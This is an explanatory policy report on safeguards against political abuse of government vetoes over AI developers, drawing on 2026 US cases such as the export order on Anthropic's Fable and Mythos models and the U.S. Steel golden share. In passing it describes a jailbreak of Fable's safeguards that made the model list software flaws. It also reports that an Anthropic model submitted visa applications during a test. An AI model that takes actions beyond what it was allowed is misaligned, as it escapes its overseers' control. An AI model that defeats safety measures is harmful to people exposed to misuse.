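# Safeguards against political abuse of a government veto over AI developers

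## What a state veto over an AI developer is, and how it can be abused

A state veto is any government power to forbid a specific decision by a company. A government might, for example, forbid an AI developer to release a new model, let foreign customers use it, or merge with a competitor. Governments have held vetoes over airports, utilities and carmakers for decades. The issue reached AI developers in the United States in 2026. Between 27 February and 3 March, the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) blacklisted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's newest models without a licence.

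The argument for such a power is that a model might help someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, and that its developer might release it anyway. Anthropic, itself an AI developer, accepts this argument, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a government power to block deployments that carry a significant risk of catastrophic harm, together with safeguards against misuse of that power. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would limit the power to four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research. But an official who can stop a dangerous release can usually also stop a harmless one by a company the official dislikes.

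### Four legal forms

A golden share is a special share, usually with little or no economic value, that lets a government block certain company decisions. The European Corporate Governance Institute briefing *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism* traces the device to the privatisations of the 1980s and 1990s, when Britain sold off utilities and defence companies but often kept one share with a veto over mergers. The legislature can create a golden share by passing a law, as Germany did for Volkswagen, or the government can agree a change to the company's articles, according to the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025). The government as a body normally holds the share, though the US president personally holds the one in U.S. Steel. The share's terms determine which decisions the holder can block. The British government's share in Royal Mail, for instance, covers moving the headquarters or tax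 residence abroad, according to the law firm Freshfields.

Ordinary shares can serve a similar purpose if the government owns enough of them. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would claim 50 per cent of every "systemically important" AI company. According to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, Sanders wants the votes and board seats partly to block harmful decisions. OpenAI has offered the government a 5 per cent stake. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that a minority stake of any size gives a government control when combined with political influence. Its best example is Renault in 2015, when the French state spent about $1.3 billion to raise its holding from 15 to almost 20 per cent and defeated a voting rule that the carmaker's board wanted. But France had a large block of shares and a law that doubled the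 votes of long-term holders, so the case is weak evidence of what a 5 per cent stake would do.

A blocking power is a statutory power to stop or reverse the release or use of an AI model. In the United States it exists only in bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each place a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, while the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. The third, the FRONTIER Act, has changed since the summer. Its July text would let the Secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or release after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

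The third form is the export or licensing order, which the Commerce Department also controls. The department can privately notify a company, in an "is-informed letter", that it needs an export licence for some activity. It has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They can reach much further when applied to AI. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat a foreigner's remote use of a model as an export, since the department's own advisory opinions had long suggested the opposite. A developer that cannot quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones has to switch the model off for everybody, as Anthropic did in June.

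The head of a government department can use a procurement blacklist to stop agencies and contractors from buying or using a company's products. Unlike other vetoes, it doesn't directly forbid the developer from doing anything. It works as a veto when an official makes the company choose between changing its terms and losing the government as a customer. The company can also lose business well beyond government contracts. The order against Anthropic barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

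### What counts as political abuse

Political abuse means using, threatening or withholding a veto to punish critics, reward allies, win votes or gain personally, rather than to serve its stated purpose. This definition depends on motive, which is hard to prove because an official can nearly always cite the stated purpose, and may partly believe it is the real reason.

Punishing a critic is the form of abuse with the most detailed recent evidence. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, and it defended those limits in public. The government then blacklisted the company. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.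 She inferred the motive from what officials did around the blacklisting, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Days before it, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act on Anthropic, which implied that the company was essential to national security. Immediately after it, his department kept negotiating a contract with the company.

A month after that finding, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The court was ruling under a second statute. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, says that the majority owed the department "more deference" on national security and considered what Anthropic does rather than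 why it does it. Under that approach, a company could not defend itself by showing that its intentions were good.

In the same dispute, Hegseth tried to extract a concession. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its products or face the blacklist. A government may bargain hard over what it buys, and Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier. The problem arises when an official bargains with a power meant for dealing with saboteurs. Officials can also seek concessions in return for easing a restriction, and those cases are harder to judge. When the Commerce Department eased its export order in late June, its letter recorded that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter gave no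 further details, and the commitment could be a sensible safety condition or a concession made in exchange for favourable treatment.

Any order against a single company helps its rivals. It becomes abuse when the official issues it for that purpose or has money in a rival. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models, and noted speculation that the earlier blacklisting explained it. That speculation is not evidence of favouritism, but outsiders cannot rule favouritism out when an order is private and the government gives no public reasons for it.

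Electoral motives are usually mixed with respectable ones. In 2024 President Biden, Vice President Harris, Donald Trump and the steelworkers' union all opposed the sale of U.S. Steel to Japan's Nippon Steel. Trump approved the sale, with conditions, the following year. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* reports that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of agencies that reviews foreign acquisitions for national security risk, had found a threat. Its members disagreed only about the remedy. The politicians who opposed the sale in 2024 may therefore have had security reasons as well as electoral ones.

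### Vetoes withheld and vetoes never issued

Withholding a veto can do as much harm as using one, and is less likely to be discovered. Suppose two developers have models with the same dangerous capability, and the government blocks only the developer whose chief executive has criticised the president. That company can challenge the order in court, but the people endangered by the other model have no order to challenge and probably do not know that anyone considered a veto.

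Rules about vetoes tend to overlook decisions not to use them. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a licensed outside assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would then have to consider issuing an order, but would not have to issue one. Congress would receive a copy of each order, but if the Secretary decided to do nothing, there would be no order to send.

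Informal pressure, in which officials get a company to comply by request or threat, leaves a similar gap because there is no formal order that anyone could publish or challenge. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June 2026, two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The account gives no sign of a bad motive, and the developer called the step short-term. But a request is hard to refuse when it comes from officials who have just shut down a competitor's product, and it does not lapse after 90 days or go to Congress.

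A power can matter even if nobody mentions it. ECGI notes that in the litigation over the Volkswagen law, the EU's Court of Justice held that golden share rights restrict the movement of capital even when the government has never used them.

Careful drafting can close part of the gap. Under the July FRONTIER text, any federal official seeking to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk would have had to use the text's emergency orders. The clause would not have covered an official who cited another ground, and it probably would not have covered one who merely asked a developer to restrict a model.

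### Seven safeguards

Multi-key consent requires several office-holders to agree before a veto takes effect. It is meant to stop one official from using the veto to settle a grudge or do a favour. A president who can dismiss all the office-holders can get round it, and so can an official who uses a power that needs only one signature. The June export order went through no interagency review, and S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that none was required.

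An independent trustee is a person outside the government's chain of command who holds and exercises the state's rights under written duties. The arrangement is meant to prevent vetoes that serve an election campaign or a private interest by taking the decision away from the politician who would benefit. A government can appoint a loyalist or sack a trustee who refuses to comply, so the arrangement depends heavily on removal protection, a rule that allows dismissal only for stated causes such as neglect or misconduct.

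Legislative approval requires the legislature to vote before a veto takes effect, or before it can continue past a short initial period. This is meant to stop a leader from acting alone against a critic, and it forces the government to give its reasons in open debate. It does little when the leader's party controls the legislature and votes as the leader wishes.

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It is meant to prevent a power from outlasting its justification and remaining available as a threat. It can fail if legislators renew the power out of habit. The July FRONTIER text applied the same idea to individual orders, limiting provisional orders to 45 days and final orders to 90, with renewal only on a new finding.

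Publishing the criteria for a veto in advance makes favouritism easier to spot, because a company can compare its treatment with that of a rival whose model is equally risky. The usual way around such criteria is a catch-all clause. The CFIUS statute, for example, lists factors for judging a threat and then, as *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* points out, lets the president consider any others that seem appropriate.

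Mandatory disclosure requires officials to publish each veto and its reasons, or at least send them to the legislature. It targets hidden bargains and false pretexts. Officials can evade it by claiming secrecy or filing incomplete explanations. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the government's side conceded in the blacklisting case that Hegseth's letters to congressional committees lacked a legally required discussion of less intrusive measures. Officials can also withhold the facts outsiders need to check a stated reason. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports that administration officials told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations of models.

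Expedited judicial review lets the company challenge a veto in court under a short deadline, often in a designated court. It works against illegal abuse, especially retaliation. Its weakness is that the law may limit what judges can examine. The CFIUS statute, for example, bars them from reviewing the president's finding of a threat. A stricter version requires the government to get a court order before the veto takes effect.

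### How to tell whether a safeguard works

A government may hold a veto for thirty years without abusing it because a rule restrained its ministers, or because no minister had a reason to abuse it. A clean record alone is therefore weak evidence that the rule works. A historical case is informative only if someone tried to misuse the power or had a strong incentive to, such as a close election or a public quarrel with the company.

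Where that condition holds, the safeguard may have blocked the misuse, or corrected it only after the company had given in or lost its customers. Officials may also have bypassed it by using another power or an informal request. Where the condition fails, or where the misuse never came up against the safeguard, the safeguard counts as "never tested", however well the rule is written. A safeguard held up if it stopped, reversed or exposed an attempted misuse in time to matter. AI developers have little time, because a new model may lead its competitors for only a few months. A company could win in court after a year and still not recover what it lost.

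Safeguards against abuse can also make a justified veto too slow. Each additional official who must consent may be absent, unpersuaded or friendly with the developer. A hearing before the veto takes effect gives a reckless company time to release its model, and if the company publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy, no later order can recall them. The July FRONTIER text tried to address this with an exception. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both if the danger was too imminent to wait. The Secretary would then have to justify the order at an expedited hearing if the developer asked for one. The exception makes sense in a real emergency, but an official with a grudge would use it first, because it requires only a claim that there was no time.

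## How the US government used blocking powers over AI developers in 2026

At the start of June 2026, the Trump administration was asking AI developers to let it test their models before release. Ten days later, it issued an order that took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide, and by July officials were reportedly choosing which companies could use new models early. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which led many observers to wonder whether the later steps were part of the same dispute.

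### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and others in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The government's time to review a model reportedly shrank from 90 days to 30 after lobbying (Chatham House, 2026, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*).

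The version Trump signed, Executive Order 14409, gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under this framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model", which depends on the model's cyber capabilities. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners.

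Trump included a clause stating that nothing in the framework authorises a mandatory licence for new models. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a White House post that went further, denying that the government was overseeing AI models at all and calling such oversight "government overreach". But the licensing clause limited only what officials could do under the framework. Another clause preserved every power that departments already had under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

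The order contains none of the seven safeguards, although a voluntary scheme needs them less. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials before deciding which models are covered, but does not need their agreement. The threshold is classified, the framework has no end date, and the order gives nobody a right to sue.

### The export order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations and, according to Fortune (2026), had repeatedly described the hacking skills of Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic.

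On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials during a call about something else. The Information broke the news in *Amazon's Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (Arab News, 2026) reported that a source had told Reuters Jassy was "among tech leaders" who had raised concerns that week. Amazon builds AI models that compete with Anthropic's, but it is also a major investor in the company. According to GeekWire, it has invested $13 billion since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more. A shutdown would hurt that investment, which makes it less likely that Jassy was trying to damage a rival.

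Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles held an emergency meeting, according to Digital Today, which cites Politico. It took them about 75 minutes to get Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the phone. The fullest account of what followed, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), relies largely on administration officials. In that account, officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". They urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with the government on the flaws. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

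The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at the company said that in a 1 p.m. call it was given 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both accounts could be true if long talks ended in an ultimatum. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

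Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter barring Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence "until further notice", and threatening criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

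According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provided some factual basis for finding such a risk, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners worldwide. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the *Harvard Law Review*, adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

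Anthropic disputed the evidence the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, publicly known vulnerabilities, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It added that testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a method that defeated them broadly. The Amazon researchers considered the jailbreak more serious and documented it as giving access to information that an attacker could use. Both descriptions may fit the same finding, because a list of flaws is useful for both repairing software and breaking into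 it.

Officials may have had a second reason. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported fears that an organisation linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which organisation or how. That concern would explain a ban based on nationality better than the jailbreak does, since an American criminal could use a jailbreak too. But the ban covered all foreigners, including those from allied countries. According to Business Recorder, Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research.

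None of the seven safeguards applied. Several senior officials took part in the discussions, but Lutnick did not need their consent. He set no end date and published no criteria. The government did not publish the letter. Axios and Anthropic revealed it on the evening of 12 June, and Bloomberg published a copy four days later. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, after the models had been offline for 11 days.

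### How the government lifted the order

Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June, when he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it.

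The withdrawal came with conditions, according to a copy of the letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

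The commitments may be reasonable for safety, but they go beyond the flaw that prompted the order, and Anthropic accepted them while its newest products were unavailable to most customers. Bove points out that the company was also preparing to go public, and investors would have worried about a government that could shut down its models at will. No official outside the administration had to approve the terms or publish them. The phrase "if circumstances change" is nearly the opposite of a published criterion, because a company cannot tell in advance what would trigger a new order.

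### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI announced a limited release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. The White House had asked OpenAI to restrict the model to a small number of government-approved partners. CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. In a memo to staff, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer", and that OpenAI had told officials this was not its preferred long-term arrangement. OpenAI agreed because it saw the limited release as a way to reach a public launch.

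A White House official described the process as collaboration with AI companies on shared approaches. The executive order partly supports this description, since it invites developers to choose early partners together with the government. But the departments had not yet built the framework. Companies also did not know which agency was in charge, because the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order against Anthropic came from the Commerce Department.

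This case also lacked all seven safeguards, and most would have had nothing to apply to because officials issued no order. Outsiders know about the approvals mainly because someone leaked Altman's memo to The Information.

### Kessler's testimony and the choice of early users

On 18 June, while the export order was still in force, two Democrats in Congress, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick 12 questions. In their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could resume. They also asked whether the department had tested every developer's models against the same standard. The answer would be strong evidence of whether it had singled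 out Anthropic.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary, answered some of these points at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. According to S&P Global, he justified the lack of an interagency review by saying that is-informed letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do. That may be how the department handles such letters, but it doesn't settle a question in the June letter about a separate duty under the Export Control Reform Act to hold an interagency review and give public notice before identifying an emerging technology for control.

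Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the testing centre CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department. If CAISI did assess the jailbreak before the order, it had little more than a day to do so.

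Democrats were the most direct critics. Jayapal complained of ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks objected that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. The Republicans who pressed Kessler were more concerned with the bureau's priorities. Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine its policies before paying for more enforcement, and Bill Huizenga asked why it had not acted on sectors that four committee chairmen had called high-risk the previous October. The hearing put Kessler's explanation on the record, but Lutnick had already withdrawn the order, and the committee never had a vote on it.

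Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. That process is formally voluntary, but after Kessler's answer, a developer that declined to follow it had reason to expect a letter like the one Anthropic received.

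In the same month, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report, which relied on two unnamed people. Anthropic had previously chosen the early users of Mythos through its own programme, Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar scheme. According to CNBC's sources, both companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary.

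Altman's memo supports CNBC's sources, at least for OpenAI in June. The White House may still be right that no law required companies to take part. But the dispute is about whether a developer could have refused without consequences, and Kessler's testimony suggests that developers could not count on that.

Choosing early users also gives officials power over companies that don't build AI. A bank that can scan its software with the newest model will find weak points sooner than a bank that cannot. An official could leave a critic's company off the list of early users, and the company might never learn that anyone had considered it. There is no public evidence that this happened, but none of the seven safeguards was in place to prevent or reveal it.

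### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies, and six of them signed a safety pledge. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

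The task force's first action again involved Anthropic. A State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said that one of the company's models had submitted visa applications during a test. The task force's leaders responded by warning all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility. The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members did not discuss any new laws or rules. They assigned Emil Michael of the Defense Department, one of the vice chairs, to build a system for companies to report breaches, jailbreaks and other problems.

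Most recently, on 3 December, the task force met the six companies and agreed deadlines for their September promises. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the details from the White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and to announce how it will introduce technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

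Some of these arrangements resemble the seven safeguards but serve different purposes. The auditors and board committees check the companies and have no say over how officials treat those companies. The task force's four leaders could become a form of multi-key consent if a veto required all four to agree, but no such rule has been announced, and all four serve under the president. The 120-day deadline is for making policy and does not end any power. The White House published the December commitments, which is more disclosure than Anthropic or OpenAI got in June, but it did so voluntarily and could stop.

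### What is known about motive

According to the government, it learned of a security flaw, asked the developer to act, and imposed the controls in the June order only when the developer would not. Sacks, giving the administration's side, alleged that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it. In a milder account, Amodei asked for more time, but the basic sequence is the same. Anthropic also understood the order to be about a jailbreak. It called the affair "a misunderstanding" in its statement and did not accuse the government of retaliation.

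Later events partly support this account. A government that only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had little reason to restrict OpenAI's comparable model two weeks later, or to lift the order within three weeks.

The evidence that the export order was retaliation is circumstantial. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. On 5 June, a week before the order, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, and Chatham House notes that some experts saw the directive as a response to that dispute. The export order was also far broader than a jailbreak seemed to require, and it did not cover GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws. Haste or the lack of a better legal tool could explain the breadth. The difference in treatment is harder to judge without test results for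 both models. On the public evidence, an honest but rushed security decision is at least as likely as a reprisal.

An official told The Information that the order was specific to Anthropic's response to the government's concerns, and that the government was unlikely to extend it to other companies. So the government issued the order because Anthropic refused to withdraw the model when asked, not only because of the flaw. If the danger was as serious as officials believed, that was a proper use of the power. But the same reasoning would let an official punish any company that refused an informal request, even one unrelated to safety.

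## The view that elected leaders should hold wide discretion

Supporters of wide discretion would leave most decisions about a veto to the president, with few procedural limits. They argue that Congress cannot list the threats in advance because nobody knows which abilities of next year's models will be dangerous. If the list is too short, a developer can lawfully release a harmful model, and if it is too long, officials will block harmless ones. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, the 2026 *Harvard Law Review* comment, similarly argues that fixed rules on when to take a golden share in an investment could be both too broad and too narrow.

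Officials may also have very little time. The June 2026 export order came about a day after the White House learned of the jailbreak, and a vote in Congress would almost certainly have taken longer. Publishing the reasons for a veto could show attackers which weakness to look for, or a foreign government what American intelligence agencies know. Voters can also remove a president who uses a veto badly, but not a trustee or a federal judge.

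Some of these arguments support less discretion than others. Urgency is a good reason to let an official act before anyone else has agreed, but not to leave the order in place for months without review. Secrecy is a reason not to publish the evidence, but officials could still show it to a judge or a congressional committee in private. The arguments about unpredictable threats and about voters would give a president wide discretion even when there is plenty of time. The golden share in U.S. Steel is a good test of these two arguments because it resulted from a year and a half of negotiations with no emergency.

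### How Trump came to hold a veto over U.S. Steel

In December 2023 Japan's Nippon Steel offered $55 a share for U.S. Steel, about 40 per cent above the market price. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) was divided over the deal. According to *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, the order that President Trump signed in June 2025, CFIUS referred the decision to President Biden on 23 December 2024, and Biden prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025 while reserving the power to issue further orders. The companies sued, arguing that Biden had made up his mind before the committee investigated.

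Trump had also promised to block the deal, but in April 2025 he ordered a new review. On 13 June he repeated Biden's finding that the purchase might threaten national security, but added that a security agreement could deal with the threat. The two presidents therefore reached opposite results from the same finding. A supporter of discretion could call this a success, because Trump got commitments that a ban would not have produced. But the finding of a threat did very little to limit what a president could do next.

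Nippon Steel agreed to invest about $11 billion by 2028, keep U.S. Steel incorporated in the United States, and put American citizens on its board and in key management jobs. The golden share gives the government one seat on the board and a set of vetoes. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, a hostile commentary, reprints the relevant clause of the company's charter, which lists ten kinds of decision that need written consent. U.S. Steel needs consent to:

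- amend its charter
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad
- cut or delay the promised investment
- close, idle or sell a plant
- depart from the government's recommendations on trade cases
- make a significant purchase of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers
- let its average spot price over six months fall below 85 per cent of a market index
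- take direct financial help from the Japanese government
- cut employees' base pay
- make major changes to where it buys raw materials and steel

The vetoes on closing plants and cutting investment are clearly linked to keeping steelmaking in the country. The price floor is harder to justify on security grounds, since it shields rival steelmakers from a price war at the expense of companies that buy steel.

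The charter also names Donald Trump personally. While he is president, U.S. Steel needs his consent or that of someone he designates, and at any other time it needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. When reporters asked about this, the White House replied that the share belonged to "whoever the president is", according to Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have*, but the charter does not support that answer. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) wrote that "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold" the share. He named William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department under secretary, to exercise his consent rights and David Shapiro, a department lawyer, to sit on the board, and he can replace either of them at any time.

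David McCall, president of the steelworkers' union, which had opposed the sale, called this part of the deal "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation," according to American Machinist's *Nippon Steel Completes US Steel Takeover*. A defender could reply that naming one person makes it obvious whom to blame, but voters would know that without Trump's name in the charter, because a future president could also direct the two departments.

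The share has no end date, although some of the vetoes do. The veto on closing the Granite City plant in Illinois ends on 18 June 2027, the veto on pay cuts in 2030, and the veto on closing other plants in 2035. Nobody has published the full security agreement, because the law makes CFIUS proceedings confidential. The public knows the main terms from company filings and a social media post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Fortune (2025) reported.

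### The *Harvard Law Review* defence

According to the *Harvard Law Review* comment, the main advantage of a golden share is flexibility. An ordinary CFIUS agreement sets fixed rules, so a ban on closing a plant applies even after the plant has lost money for years. With a golden share, the company can explain why it wants to close the plant and the government can agree, as part of what the comment calls an "ongoing dialogue". This advantage would probably be greater for AI, where a rule written for one generation of models may make no sense for the next.

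A company that expects to need the president's consent next year has a reason to please the president this year, including on matters unrelated to the veto. It might stop criticising the administration, for example. A fixed rule gives officials less to bargain with than wide discretion does, and it lets outsiders check whether the government applied it fairly.

The comment also argues that the share makes the company somewhat like an agent of the government, because a veto can force it to put the national interest ahead of its own. That may be tolerable for a steelmaker, but it could be a problem for an AI developer. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, which would have been much harder if the government had held such a share in it.

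Critics had called the golden share a worrying use of government power, but according to the comment, the companies consented to it. The government can obtain a golden share through CFIUS only if the companies agree, and they can always abandon the deal. Both companies wanted this deal badly enough to sue for it. The Associated Press reported, however, that the risk of a permanent ban forced Nippon Steel to offer the golden share and more investment. Nippon Steel still consented, since it could have abandoned the deal and kept making steel in Japan. An AI developer facing a ban on its newest model, as Anthropic was in June 2026, has no comparable alternative, because releasing models is its business.

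The comment is more cautious than its conclusion suggests. It says golden shares "may only rarely be the right solution", and that the choice will stay with the executive branch until Congress adds more guardrails to the CFIUS process. It also acknowledges that courts could do little about a bad decision, because the CFIUS statute and the 2014 *Ralls* ruling leave companies mainly with constitutional claims. Supporters of discretion can accept this limited court review as long as voters provide the check instead.

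### What happened at Granite City

The government first used the share within three months. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City and concentrate the work at its plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana. According to the Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025), Lutnick then told the company that Trump would use his golden share power, and on 19 September the company reversed its decision, saying it would supply slabs to Granite City "indefinitely". The White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority".

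The *Harvard Law Review* comment says the government exercised its veto over a closure that would soon have put 800 people out of work. U.S. Steel, however, had said it would not lay off any of the roughly 800 workers or cut their pay, and Manufacturing Dive reported that it also promised to keep the plant in working condition. The union did not trust these assurances and accused the company of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments. The union had some reason for suspicion, because the company had idled one of the plant's two blast furnaces in 2019 and the other in 2023.

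Because the company backed down after a warning, nobody had to decide whether the veto applied. The charter makes an exception for temporary idling, and U.S. Steel might have argued that its plan qualified. It is also unclear how much the company and the administration talked. The company mentioned "positive and productive conversations" but refused to discuss them, and the public account contains only Lutnick's warning and the company's reversal.

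The security case for the intervention is weak, and the intervention looks mainly like an attempt to protect local jobs. Granite City was not making raw steel at the time, and the company planned to move the slab processing to other American plants, so the country would have lost little or no output. The plant makes sheet steel for construction, containers, pipes and cars. The trade analyst Scott Lincicome, quoted in Techdirt, wrote that the US military needs very little domestic steel and buys none of it from U.S. Steel. A defender can say that spare capacity matters in a long war, and both Trump and Biden have treated economic security as part of national security. But if any threat to a factory counts as a threat to national security, the stated purpose no longer limits the veto.

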